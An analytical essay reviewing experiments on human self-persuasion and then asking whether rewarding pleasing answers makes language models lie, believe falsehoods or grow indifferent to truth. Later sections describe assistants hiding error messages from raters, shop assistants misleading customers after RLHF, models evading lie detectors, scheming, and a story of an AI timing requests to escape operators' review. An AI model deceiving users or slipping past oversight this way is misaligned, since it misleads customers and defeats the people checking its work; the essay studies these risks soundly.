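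The contestants stated their private belief again and then met four employers one at a time. They told each employer, in a single sentence, the percentage chance that they were in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study their face and body language. Employers earned money for accurate judgments. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the chance employers gave a contestant by an estimated 0.32 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The estimate fell only slightly, to 0.29, after controlling for the number the contestant had said aloud. Employers therefore seem to have responded to something in the contestants' manner as well as to the claim, as Trivers would expect.

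The gain from self-deception itself would be small. If expecting an interview raises private confidence by 4 to 6 points, it should raise an employer's estimate by 1 or 2 points. Even that estimate assumes that confidence people have talked themselves into looks the same to an employer as confidence based on a black ball, which is at least partly good evidence.

If self-deception protects people from detection, private confidence should matter more when the audience is better at detecting lies. To test this, employers in a third of the sessions took a three-minute tutorial on recognising liars, with tips about fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and mismatched facial expressions. This was the most direct test of the theory, but the randomisation went wrong, and very few contestants in these sessions saw a misleading ball. Almost everyone with good news really was in the top two, so the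 analysis could not properly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

Taken at face value, the results go against the theory. The trained employers gave contestants who really were in the top two a probability about 14 points higher, and private confidence did not help contestants at all. Schwardmann and van der Weele report the data for completeness and draw no conclusion from them, which seems right. Their experiment shows that confidence persuades untrained strangers, but not that believers convince a wary audience more easily than liars do.

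### Choosing what evidence to see

In the interview experiment, the researchers chose what evidence people received. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose what evidence they look at, and several of the routes to self-deception described earlier depend on their doing so.

In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017, *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*) asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus that depended on how effective it was. Some had to present Mark as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest could give whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, they watched short videos of him and could stop at any break. Some viewers saw Mark recycle and return a wallet in the early videos, then catcall and punch a friend in the later ones. Others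 saw roughly the reverse order.

Participants who had to present Mark as likable stopped watching sooner if the videos of him behaving well came first. Their own opinions of him were also more favourable, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. By stopping early, they avoided seeing him behave badly, so they did not have to hide it from themselves.

This is weaker evidence of changed belief than the interview experiment. An opinion about a fictional man is hard to score for accuracy, so the writers had little to lose by repeating what they had just written. Stopping early is also a sensible way to save time when the bonus depends only on the speech, and it becomes a bias only if the writers then forget how little they saw.

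Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, studied beliefs that could be checked against the facts. They gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own results. The other half estimated their results before learning about the essay. Both the essay and the estimates paid bonuses of up to $2 to those who did best, so people who had already written the essay still had a reason to estimate accurately.

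The essay writers estimated that they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, while the people who estimated first said 22.5. Both groups averaged just under 24. The essay writers also thought they had beaten 73 percent of the other participants, while the people who estimated first said 70 percent. The correct average was about 50. Having to persuade raised both estimates, which made the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

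Some participants could pick ten of the questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had answered 79.7 percent of their chosen questions correctly, against 67.4 percent for those about to be paid for accuracy. The essay writers' figure almost exactly matched their score on the whole test, so their choices did not flatter them. The gap arose because the group paid for accuracy chose harder questions, perhaps to settle their doubts. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, the essay writers did choose a flattering sample. They had answered 75 percent of their chosen questions correctly, about 12 points better than on the whole test.

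The students who wrote the essay first also gave estimates 1.7 questions higher, but with only 50 people in each group this difference was not statistically significant. The gap between estimated and real scores did differ significantly between the groups, by 2.8 questions, partly because the essay writers' real scores happened to be about one question lower.

Soldà and colleagues also expected the essay to shift beliefs most when people could choose their own feedback, less when they saw a fixed sample of ten questions, and least when they saw none. They found no clear evidence of this. The result also counts slightly against Kunda's account, but differences between such small effects are hard to detect even with 600 participants.

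Reviewers gave somewhat higher scores to people who wrote the essay first. Attributing this to confidence assumes that the order of the tasks affected reviewers in no other way, but people who wrote the essay first may have written better essays because they were less tired. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence on persuasiveness only "suggestive".

Von Hippel co-wrote both studies, and Trivers co-wrote the one about Mark. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the studies, but it makes the independent work of Schwardmann and van der Weele more valuable.

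### Debaters who argue for a randomly chosen side

Students in a laboratory have little practice at persuading and little to gain from it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele therefore went to four international debating competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 motions. Debaters know that the rules assign each team at random to support or oppose the motion, so they cannot take their assignment as a hint about which side is right.

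The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before the debate they gave private probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true. For example, one motion regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement. The debaters had to judge whether more than 35 percent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen area, within which people cross borders without passport checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. A payment rule gave them a reason to be honest. A debater who stated a probability r won a cash prize with probability

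w = 1 − (R − r)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who believes a statement is 60 percent likely to be true has the best chance of winning by saying 0.6.

Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7.2 percentage points. Debaters thought that statements that helped their side were more likely to be true and that statements that hurt it were less likely. They also became more confident in their side's case. The two sides differed by 5.9 points on the chance that teams supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, where the debaters' own skill was irrelevant. When they divided money between charities, including some connected to the motion, the two sides' choices hardly differed before the debate.

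The effect persisted after the debaters had heard the other side for an hour. The gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points after the debate, and the change from before the debate could be due to chance, although the debaters could now list more arguments for the opposing side. At the online competitions, about 80 percent of this gap remained when the debaters answered factual questions again on the second day. Rehearsal for an audience cannot easily explain that, since they had argued about at least one other subject by then.

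The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 points among the less experienced, but experience made no difference to how much debaters overrated their side's case. Knowing about the bias evidently does not prevent it, since the judges at the online competitions, many of them experienced debaters themselves, correctly predicted that debaters would be biased. They somewhat overestimated the effect on factual beliefs.

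### Raising the price of a wrong answer

If the debaters were only pretending, or had a more accurate estimate they could consult when it mattered, a larger prize should have made their answers more accurate. In the online competitions, the researchers randomly set each team's prize in each round at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the larger prize caused this.

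This result is less decisive than the tenfold increase in the prize suggests. Under the payment rule, misstating a belief by 4 points, about half the gap between the two sides, lowers the chance of winning by only 0.16 percentage points. That is worth 8 cents with a €50 prize and less than one cent with a €5 prize. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the bias cost debaters much more, about €2 with the larger prize, because the judges, who answered the same questions without having a side, would have won more often. But the judges may have been more accurate partly because they knew more. If most debaters moved by only a few points, even the large prize gave them little reason to correct themselves. The experiment makes large, deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but it cannot rule out that people would answer more accurately if small errors were expensive.

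### Whether persuading oneself is self-deception

A debater could change their mind without any motive to deceive themselves. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments in favour of a motion will find more of them than arguments against. If they then judge the motion by the arguments they can remember, and forget how they collected them, they will overrate it. This could happen to anyone who collects arguments for one side, even if nobody will ever hear them. Zhang and Rand (2025) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

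The debating study offers some support for this explanation. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 percent of the effect on confidence. They accept that their experiment cannot show whether people persuade themselves in order to persuade others or as a by-product of preparing a case. Judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs suited their side, but the evidence for this is weak.

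The interview experiment's result is harder to explain as a by-product of preparing arguments, because the contestants gave their estimates before arguing for anything and had no essay or speech to prepare. Still, a person who hears that €15 depends on seeming clever may immediately start thinking about the puzzles that went well.

A debater may forget the opposing arguments by accident or because forgetting them is convenient. The difference matters a great deal for Trivers's theory, but less to someone trying to catch liars, because the debater will sound sincere either way.

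### How far belief moves

Wanting to persuade changes private belief modestly. Researchers compare studies that used different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. When Schwardmann and van der Weele combined their two samples, the prospect of an interview moved belief by 0.31 standard deviations. In Soldà and colleagues' online experiment, the effect on estimated scores was 0.11. Debaters on opposite sides differed by 0.26 on factual beliefs, but that gap combines shifts in opposite directions, so each side probably moved by only about half as much.

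Some laboratory studies report far larger effects. In a simulated trial published by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues in 1995, 94 people negotiated in pairs as opposing parties and earned money for predicting the judge's award. The two predictions in a pair differed by about $25,000 more when people learned their roles before reading the case than when they learned them afterwards, an effect of 0.93 standard deviations. This fits the finding above that a goal affects judgment most when people have it before they see the evidence. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, this effect was 0.39 standard deviations. Averaged across that study's two main measures, the effect was about half the original.

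Averaged over all three of its measures, the debating study found an effect about a fifth as large as the laboratory average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory average may be higher because journals may favour striking results and laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easily swayed. In the debating study, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but close to zero or slightly reversed for a few other motions. The smaller estimates are therefore the better guide to the usual effect, although the effect on a particular topic can be quite different.

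People who wanted to persuade leaned towards the convenient answer, but the facts still influenced what they believed. In the interview experiment, confidence rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each point people had scored on the test. A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost one, so the prospect of €15 raised confidence by about as much as getting one more of the 15 puzzles right. The essay writers in Soldà and colleagues' experiment likewise shifted their estimates by less than one question out of 30, and those estimates still rose and fell with their real scores.

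## When training for approval would favour a changed belief over a lie

In the experiments on interviews and debates, people who wanted to win over an audience came to believe their own case slightly more. Preference training also rewards a language model for winning over an audience, but the model may not come to believe the pleasing things it says, because Trivers's argument depends on facts about human audiences and human minds that may not hold in training.

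The basic logic of selection carries over from humans to language models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says we should expect AIs to have patterns of thought that produce behaviour which gets those patterns selected. If raters like to hear that a phone supports 5G, training will strengthen whatever in the shopping assistant produces that sentence. A willingness to lie and a sincere false belief both produce it, so we can't tell from this principle which to expect. In the human case, von Hippel and Trivers argued that lying has extra disadvantages, because liars give themselves away, lying takes effort, and people punish lies more than mistakes.

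### Why raters reward falsehoods

The question arises only if training rewards pleasing falsehoods more than the truth. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a result about raters who see only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant has to install software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add to its command an instruction that discards error messages, so the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

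Suppose a rater would score a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped installation at 0. If the log shows no error and the rater thinks there is a one in three chance of a hidden failure, they give it −2. Hiding the error therefore scores 3 points higher than showing it, although the rater would score it 1 point lower if they knew. Hiding errors would score worse than showing them only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

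Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an assistant makes raters overestimate its work more than the best possible assistant would, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the assistant does worse work in order to display the good work it has done. Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated both with examples from childhood in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is inflating, while one who keeps carrying the broom past parents who are trying to watch television is overjustifying. Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They then prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best to them, the behaviour that looks best must involve inflation, overjustification or both.

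The theorem explains why training can reward a falsehood, but not what the assistant believes. Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately chose a definition of deception that ignores the agent's mental processes. Under this definition, a system that learns by trial and error to mislead people counts as deceptive even if it has no idea what they think.

In the mathematical model, the assistant always knows what happened, but on a real computer, a command that discards error messages may hide them from the assistant as well as from the rater. An assistant that has learned to use such commands could report success without knowing about the failure, like the car seller who never lets a mechanic look at the engine. Training would have led to the false belief by changing how the assistant gathers evidence.

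### What a lie gives away

A car buyer can watch the seller's face for signs of lying, but a rater usually sees only text. An assistant that lies might contradict itself later, but if it stays consistent, an ordinary rater sees no sign that it is lying.

For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer, may be a further clue, because lying might make it longer. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Truthful answers took about 10 percent fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma-4-e4b, 51 percent fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68 percent fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. Gemma also skipped reasoning in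 28 percent of its answers as a truth-teller and 6 percent as a liar.

This looks like the mental effort of lying, and some traces support that interpretation. GPT-OSS sometimes identified the correct answer, ruled it out and picked another. But Morales and colleagues had expected indifference to the truth to take the least reasoning, since an indifferent speaker does not need to suppress the truth. Instead, indifference took about as much reasoning as lying in two models and 29 percent more in Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because the models did not really become indifferent. Random guessing among four options would be correct 25 percent of the time, but GPT-OSS chose the correct answer 76 percent of the time and Gemma 12 percent.

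Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the extra tokens may have gone to working out how to play an unusual role. Qwen sometimes generated text about whether the instruction was a test of its safety guidelines. A model that had learned to lie through training would have no such instruction to interpret, so its lies might take no more reasoning than its true statements.

Inspecting a model's internals is a more direct way to catch a lie. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers a case where we could reliably read an AI's beliefs and ensure that it reported them honestly, so we could expose a dangerous plan by asking about it. The paper applies Trivers's theory and argues that evolutionary pressure could favour AIs that believe a flattering account of themselves. If an AI sincerely believed that a dangerous plan was safe for humans, asking about the plan would not reveal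 the danger.

The argument is strongest in this situation because it depends on an inspector who can compare statements with beliefs, which ordinary preference training lacks. The paper is also mainly about competition among many AIs, where people keep some and switch off others. That process could favour sincere but mistaken AIs even if the training of any single model did not.

### The cost of keeping two accounts

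Lying takes people mental effort, but a network may be able to do it with very little computation. If its activations already separate true claims from false ones, it only has to answer "yes" when a customer asks about a claim it represents as false. The stored fact can stay unchanged and still be used for other tasks.

Some evidence suggests that deceptive answers are harder to sustain. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a drawback. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models that answered immediately favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time, and reasoning first generally made them more honest.

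The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the activations. In all three cases, deceptive choices switched to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Within a single reasoning trace, the model's preference also stayed deceptive for shorter stretches than it stayed honest. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of activation space, so a small change is enough to move the model out of them.

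If this holds for lies that training has rewarded, training would tend to favour a changed belief over a lie, because a model that keeps reverting to the truth gets less reward. But the study measured whether models recommend deception to someone else, not whether they lie themselves. Earlier training may also have made honesty these models' default, and a lie that raters had rewarded thousands of times could become just as stable.

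### Whether raters punish intent

The reward in preference training does not depend on whether the assistant knew its answer was false. If a rater looks up the phone and finds it has no 5G, an assistant that lied receives the same penalty as one that believed its answer.

Raters could punish intent if they had evidence of it. If a model wrote in its reasoning that the phone lacks 5G but the customer would prefer a "yes", a rater who read this might mark the answer down more heavily than an honest error. Lies would then be riskier than sincere mistakes, as they are for people, but only because the rater can see more than the answer.

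### A model of the payoffs

A small model, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how these costs combine. Let telling the unwelcome truth earn 0 and a pleasing falsehood earn a. If the assistant lies, there is a chance π that something detects the mismatch between what it says and what it represents, and detection costs it d. Keeping two accounts, one for its own use and one for the customer, costs k. A believer avoids those costs but loses m when the false belief spoils other tasks. The average rewards are then

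Lying: a − πd − k

Believing: a − m

Believing earns more when

m < πd + k

The reward a doesn't affect this comparison, because both strategies earn it. Increasing the reward for pleasing answers makes falsehood more attractive without favouring either strategy.

Let a = 5, π = 0.3, d = 10, k = 0.5 and m = 1. Here k is what the assistant would lose if it accidentally told the truth one time in ten. Lying earns 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5 and believing earns 4, so the changed belief does better. Suppose instead that raters see only text and lying takes no effort, so π and k are both 0. Lying then earns 5 and believing still earns 4. Ordinary preference training is closer to this second case, so any appreciable loss from holding the false belief is enough to favour the lie.

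The table adds two cases with a stronger lie detector.

| Case | Lying | Believing | Telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, no effort (π = 0, k = 0, m = 1) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Weak detector (π = 0.3, k = 0.5, m = 1) | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Strong detector (π = 0.6, k = 0.5, m = 1) | −1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Strong detector, fact used in many tasks (π = 0.6, k = 0.5, m = 8) | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |

The strong detector makes lying worse than telling the truth, but truth is the best option only if the false belief also loses more reward than the falsehood gains, as in the last row. If raters check the claim and stop rewarding it, a falls for both liars and believers, whereas lie detection penalises only liars.

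### Lie detectors as a selection pressure

Training a model against a lie detector may therefore lead it to believe falsehoods sincerely instead of lying. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that AIs will probably face even closer scrutiny for lies than humans do, especially if we learn to detect lies from their internals. This could select for AIs that sincerely believe they have the goals their developers intended, even when they don't. The paper gives this as a key reason to use lie detectors only for testing, not for training.

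Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI that is mistaken about its own alignment counts as a schemer only if, at some level, it is still following such a plan and some process in it is ready to act when the time comes. Pinker similarly asked for evidence that, in human self-deception, the mind holds an accurate representation somewhere. An AI that had only acquired a false belief about itself would have no hidden plan for an inspector to find.

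A model could also keep its true belief but represent it in a form the detector misses. In the payoff model, this lowers π, so training again favours lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with lie detectors produced honest models under some conditions and models that evaded detection under others.

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI could deceive its operators without lying or holding a false belief. They argue that training may teach an AI to avoid thinking about fooling them, but it doesn't change the facts about the world that can make deception useful. A capable AI may still end up fooling them through reasoning that looks innocent at every step.

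In one deliberately fanciful story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and long instructions are delayed because human operators read them first. Training has taught the AI to drop any thought about avoiding this review. The AI still notices that delays vary with the length of a message and with who is on duty, and it treats them as an ordinary scheduling problem. It turns the problem into an abstract diagram and works out that it should send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The long instructions then escape close review, although the AI never thought about deceiving anyone.

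The AI in this story has a true but incomplete picture: it knows when delays occur but has not let itself learn why. It is more like a self-deceiver who avoids evidence than one who believes a falsehood. A developer can't prevent this simply by forbidding more thoughts, because looking at a problem in a different way is useful in almost every task. One remedy is to ensure that deceiving the operators really wouldn't help the AI achieve its aims. Another is to understand its reasoning well enough to ensure that harmless steps never combine into deception. The story supports the view that punishing deceptive thoughts is not enough, but it is not evidence that training changes beliefs.

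### Why training may not reach the better-paid state

The payoff model compares finished states, but training reaches them through many small changes to the weights, each of which slightly raises the language model's reward. Training can fail to reach a state with a higher reward if the steps towards it lower the reward, or if an easier change comes first and leaves little more reward to gain.

Suppose the assistant starts out accurate and honest, and the shop sells 1,000 phones without 5G. A general habit of answering "yes" would raise its reward on all of them at once, while changing what it believes might require altering as many as 1,000 separate beliefs. The assistant that Liang and colleagues tested read the product details from a table in its instructions, so there may be no stored fact to alter, and it would have to misread the table to state a falsehood sincerely. Both points favour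 lying or indifference to the truth. They have less of an advantage when a single claim comes up in thousands of conversations, such as that the shop's own brand is the most reliable, because altering one belief would be enough.

Research on forgetting gives more reason to expect a model to retain facts through training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers supplied from outside. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed performance on those benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only by making the model worse on them.

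Their explanation is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of successful answers the model already produces, so among many equally successful solutions it tends to find one close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the smaller losses to training on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers regenerated at each pass through the data also substantially reduced forgetting.

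Shenfeld and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more two models' answer probabilities differ. Many developers also subtract a multiple of it from the reward, to keep the model near its starting point. If the assistant's chance of saying "yes" to a customer rises from 5 to 95 percent, the divergence is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65

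A lying assistant incurs this penalty only on customers' questions. One that has changed its belief will also answer neutral questions differently, so it incurs the penalty on those too when they appear in training. If they never appear, the penalty does not favour the lie over the changed belief.

These studies didn't test a reward for saying something false, which would push directly against the model's existing knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded success at the new task, which didn't. Broad benchmarks could also miss a change in one belief about one product.

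The changes to the weights are also limited. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The pattern also held for direct preference optimization, and KL penalties had little effect on how many weights changed.

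Preference training may have changed what the model believes even though it left most of the weights unchanged. Altering a particular belief may require changing only a few weights, and the changes were spread across nearly all layers rather than confined to any final stage that turns knowledge into answers.

### Which beliefs should move most easily

If other tasks protect the beliefs they rely on, training should most easily change beliefs that those tasks rarely use. These include vague claims, such as that a phone is ideal for creative people, and claims nobody can check, such as that its buyers are happier than they would have been with another phone. The model may already make such claims sometimes and deny them at other times. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the favourable answers, which may already be sincere.

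Training is also likely to favour a changed belief over a lie when the claim is about the model itself. People will approve of an assistant that says it considered only the customer's interests, and believing this falsely would harm its performance on few training tasks. *Scheming AIs* discusses a related possibility, drawing on a 2020 argument by Xu. A model might cooperate with training because it believes this will preserve its present goals. If it came to believe that preserving them was impossible, it would lose that reason to cooperate. Training might then have a relatively simple way to improve its performance, which is to make it believe that preservation is possible, whether or not it is.

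Beliefs that many tasks depend on should be the hardest to change. A model that believed 7 × 8 is 54 would make mistakes in accounts, programs and recipes. If raters approved of that answer in one setting, training would more likely produce a model that says 54 there and uses 56 everywhere else. The 5G claim is in between, since few tasks depend on one phone's features.

This resembles Kunda's finding that people can believe what they want only when they can find enough support for it. People are limited by evidence they cannot explain away, but contrary evidence limits a model in training only if ignoring it lowers its reward. Developers can therefore protect a belief by adding tasks that depend on it, which raises m. They can do this much more easily for product features than for a model's claims about its own motives.

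### Whether the result would be a belief

Training can favour a changed belief over a lie only if the states it produces are beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model's internal states count as beliefs only if truth is the standard for them, and that training for truthfulness can establish this standard. They acknowledge that even this training may connect the model only to what raters believe is true. Training for approval weakens the connection to truth further, because raters may reward an answer they like without believing it.

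Training usually rewards a model for more than one thing, which may include correct code and arithmetic as well as pleasant conversation. If a state helps the assistant both answer customers and solve coding or arithmetic problems, truth is still part of the standard for that state, but if it affects only the assistant's sales talk, the standard is approval. This is a problem for the prediction that unverifiable and self-regarding beliefs will change most easily, because other tasks put the least pressure towards truth on those beliefs. Training may therefore make the model indifferent to the truth in those cases instead of giving it a sincere false belief.

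Hofweber and colleagues also point out that when fine-tuning changes a belief, the change comes from outside rather than from the model responding to reasons. Someone who deceives himself about a car usually does so by misreading or avoiding evidence, whereas a change to the weights can install the conclusion without giving the model any argument for it. The new belief may then conflict with other things the model represents. Coherence would require the model to resolve the conflict, but training pushes it to do so only if the inconsistency lowers its reward.

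Hofweber and colleagues' measure of belief could not settle whether the assistant believes its claim. They divide the probability that a model assents to a claim by the total probability that it assents or dissents. If the assistant says "yes" with probability 0.76, "no" with probability 0.04 and otherwise avoids the question, its strength of belief is 0.95. They say the measure fails for models that have learned to lie, because it depends entirely on what the model says.

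## Experiments that reward pleasing answers and then measure belief

An experiment can show whether rewarding pleasing answers changes a model's beliefs only if it measures what the model tells users and what it treats as true, both before and after training. Few do all of this. In the best-known one, the model's statements changed much more than its measured beliefs. Two studies from late 2026 are harder to interpret as showing the same pattern.

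### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang and colleagues designed a simulated shop that gave the assistant an incentive to mislead customers. A customer chooses among three products and asks for one with a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the assistant's product table listed that feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. Customers are happiest if they can have the feature at the lowest price, so the assistant can easily please them by saying that the cheapest product has it. Each of the 1,200 original scenarios had three versions, giving 3,600 conversations.

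The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and versions of them trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. For each reply, another language model recorded whether the assistant said the product had the feature, said it lacked the feature, or left the matter uncertain. The table shows how often the assistants said the product had the feature.

| Feature in the product table | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after |
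|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The training raised the satisfaction ratings it rewarded, and more than 80 percent of replies now earned the top one. It also weakened the link between the product table and the assistant's claims, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The trained Llama-3-8b still claimed a feature 30 percentage points more often when the table listed it as present than when the table listed it as absent.

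The trained assistants also misled customers without saying anything false. One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The table listed a more expensive model as having the filter but did not give the cheapest model's filter type. The trained assistant said the cheapest "may meet your requirement", praised its price, and mentioned the more expensive model without saying that it had the filter. Replies of this kind became more common, and the harm each did to the customer's choice nearly doubled. An assistant can mislead in this way without holding a false belief, so a change of belief cannot fully explain what the assistants learned.

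Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. They base this partly on separately asking the model whether it believed a product had a given feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options. They used the probability of "yes" as the measure of belief. After training, the assistants claimed features far more often, and the increase was largest where this measured belief was low.

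### The Bullshit Index

The Bullshit Index summarises how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, let p be the model's belief, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. Because y takes only two values, the correlation can be written as

r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

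Here m₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average belief in the others, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

An index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs, which is indifference to truth. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, as they do for sincere speakers (r near 1) and for systematic liars, who claim the opposite of what they believe (r near −1). In the shop, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

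A small example shows what the index can and cannot detect. Suppose products 1 and 2 have a feature and products 3 and 4 lack it. The model's beliefs that each product has it are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims the feature for products 1, 2 and 3. Its average belief is 0.63 for the products it recommends and 0.1 for the other. The standard deviation of the four beliefs is 0.354, and q is 0.75, so

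r = (0.63 − 0.1) / 0.354 × √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.65

and the index is about 0.35. The next table compares this model with three others.

| Speaker | Beliefs about products 1 to 4 | Products claimed to have the feature | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.01 |
| False claim, belief unchanged | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| False claim, belief partly changed | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.19 |
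| False claim, belief changed | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.01 |

If belief in product 3 has moved to 0.8, the index is about 0.01, the same as for the honest speaker, so a low index can result from either honesty or a belief that has moved to match the claim.

A high index is more informative. If the assistants' beliefs had fully followed their claims, the index would not have risen by 0.285. But the rise does not show that their beliefs stayed the same. In the third row of the table, belief in the false claim has doubled, and the index is still well above the honest speaker's.

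The index also needs both beliefs and claims to vary. If the model claimed the feature for all four products, there would be no m₀ and the correlation would be undefined. Too little variation may explain the high values that Liang and colleagues report for larger models, 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o. They computed these only on scenarios whose instructions stated a flaw, such as the high risk of an investment fund. A model that reads its instructions correctly will believe in the flaw nearly every time, so its beliefs will probably vary too little to correlate strongly with its claims. The two values are therefore weak evidence that these models were indifferent to the truth.

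### What the belief question can show

A habit of saying "yes" to customers could carry over to the belief question, which would make the gap between beliefs and claims look smaller than it is. Finding a large gap anyway is fairly good evidence that the training did more than teach the model to say "yes" to everything, and that at least some of the false claims were not sincere.

The size of the gap is less certain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a single token may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The question also has no "I don't know" option, so if the table leaves a feature unspecified, a 50 percent probability could mean that the model has no idea or that it expects half of such products to have the feature.

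The larger limitation is that the product table stays in the assistant's instructions, so the model can answer the belief question largely by reading the table. This made a changed belief unlikely from the start, so a correct answer is weak evidence about whether training changes beliefs about facts stored only in the weights, such as which brands tend to break down.

Conversations in which the table left the feature unspecified are the exception. There the model has to rely on a general expectation, which training can change. The odds of a false claim also rose most in these conversations. In one, a customer asked which of three microwave ovens had a quick-start button. The table listed the button for two and left it unspecified for the cheapest, but the trained assistant said that all three had it. It may have made this up with no regard for the truth. Or training may have taught it to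 expect that products in this shop have whatever the customer wants, which would be a changed belief. Comparing the probability of "yes" before and after training in these conversations alone would be a better test of changed belief than the overall index.

### A judge that is wrong about fruit

In an older experiment, *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained models to satisfy a judge with a known bias. They used short passages with questions about them, and had GPT-4 write additional passages about fruit. They trained a small language model to judge answers but reversed the labels on the fruit questions, so it approved false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else. They then trained other models either on the answers this judge approved or by reinforcement learning with its approval as the reward. These models learned to give false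 answers about fruit.

Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether the models believed these answers by changing the passage. Suppose a passage says that John's car is blue and the model answers "red". The researchers then rewrite the passage to say the car is red. If the model now answers "green", it is avoiding whichever answer the passage supports. It can do that only by using the true answer, so the researchers call this a lie. If the model gives the same answer to both passages, the test is inconclusive about what it believes.

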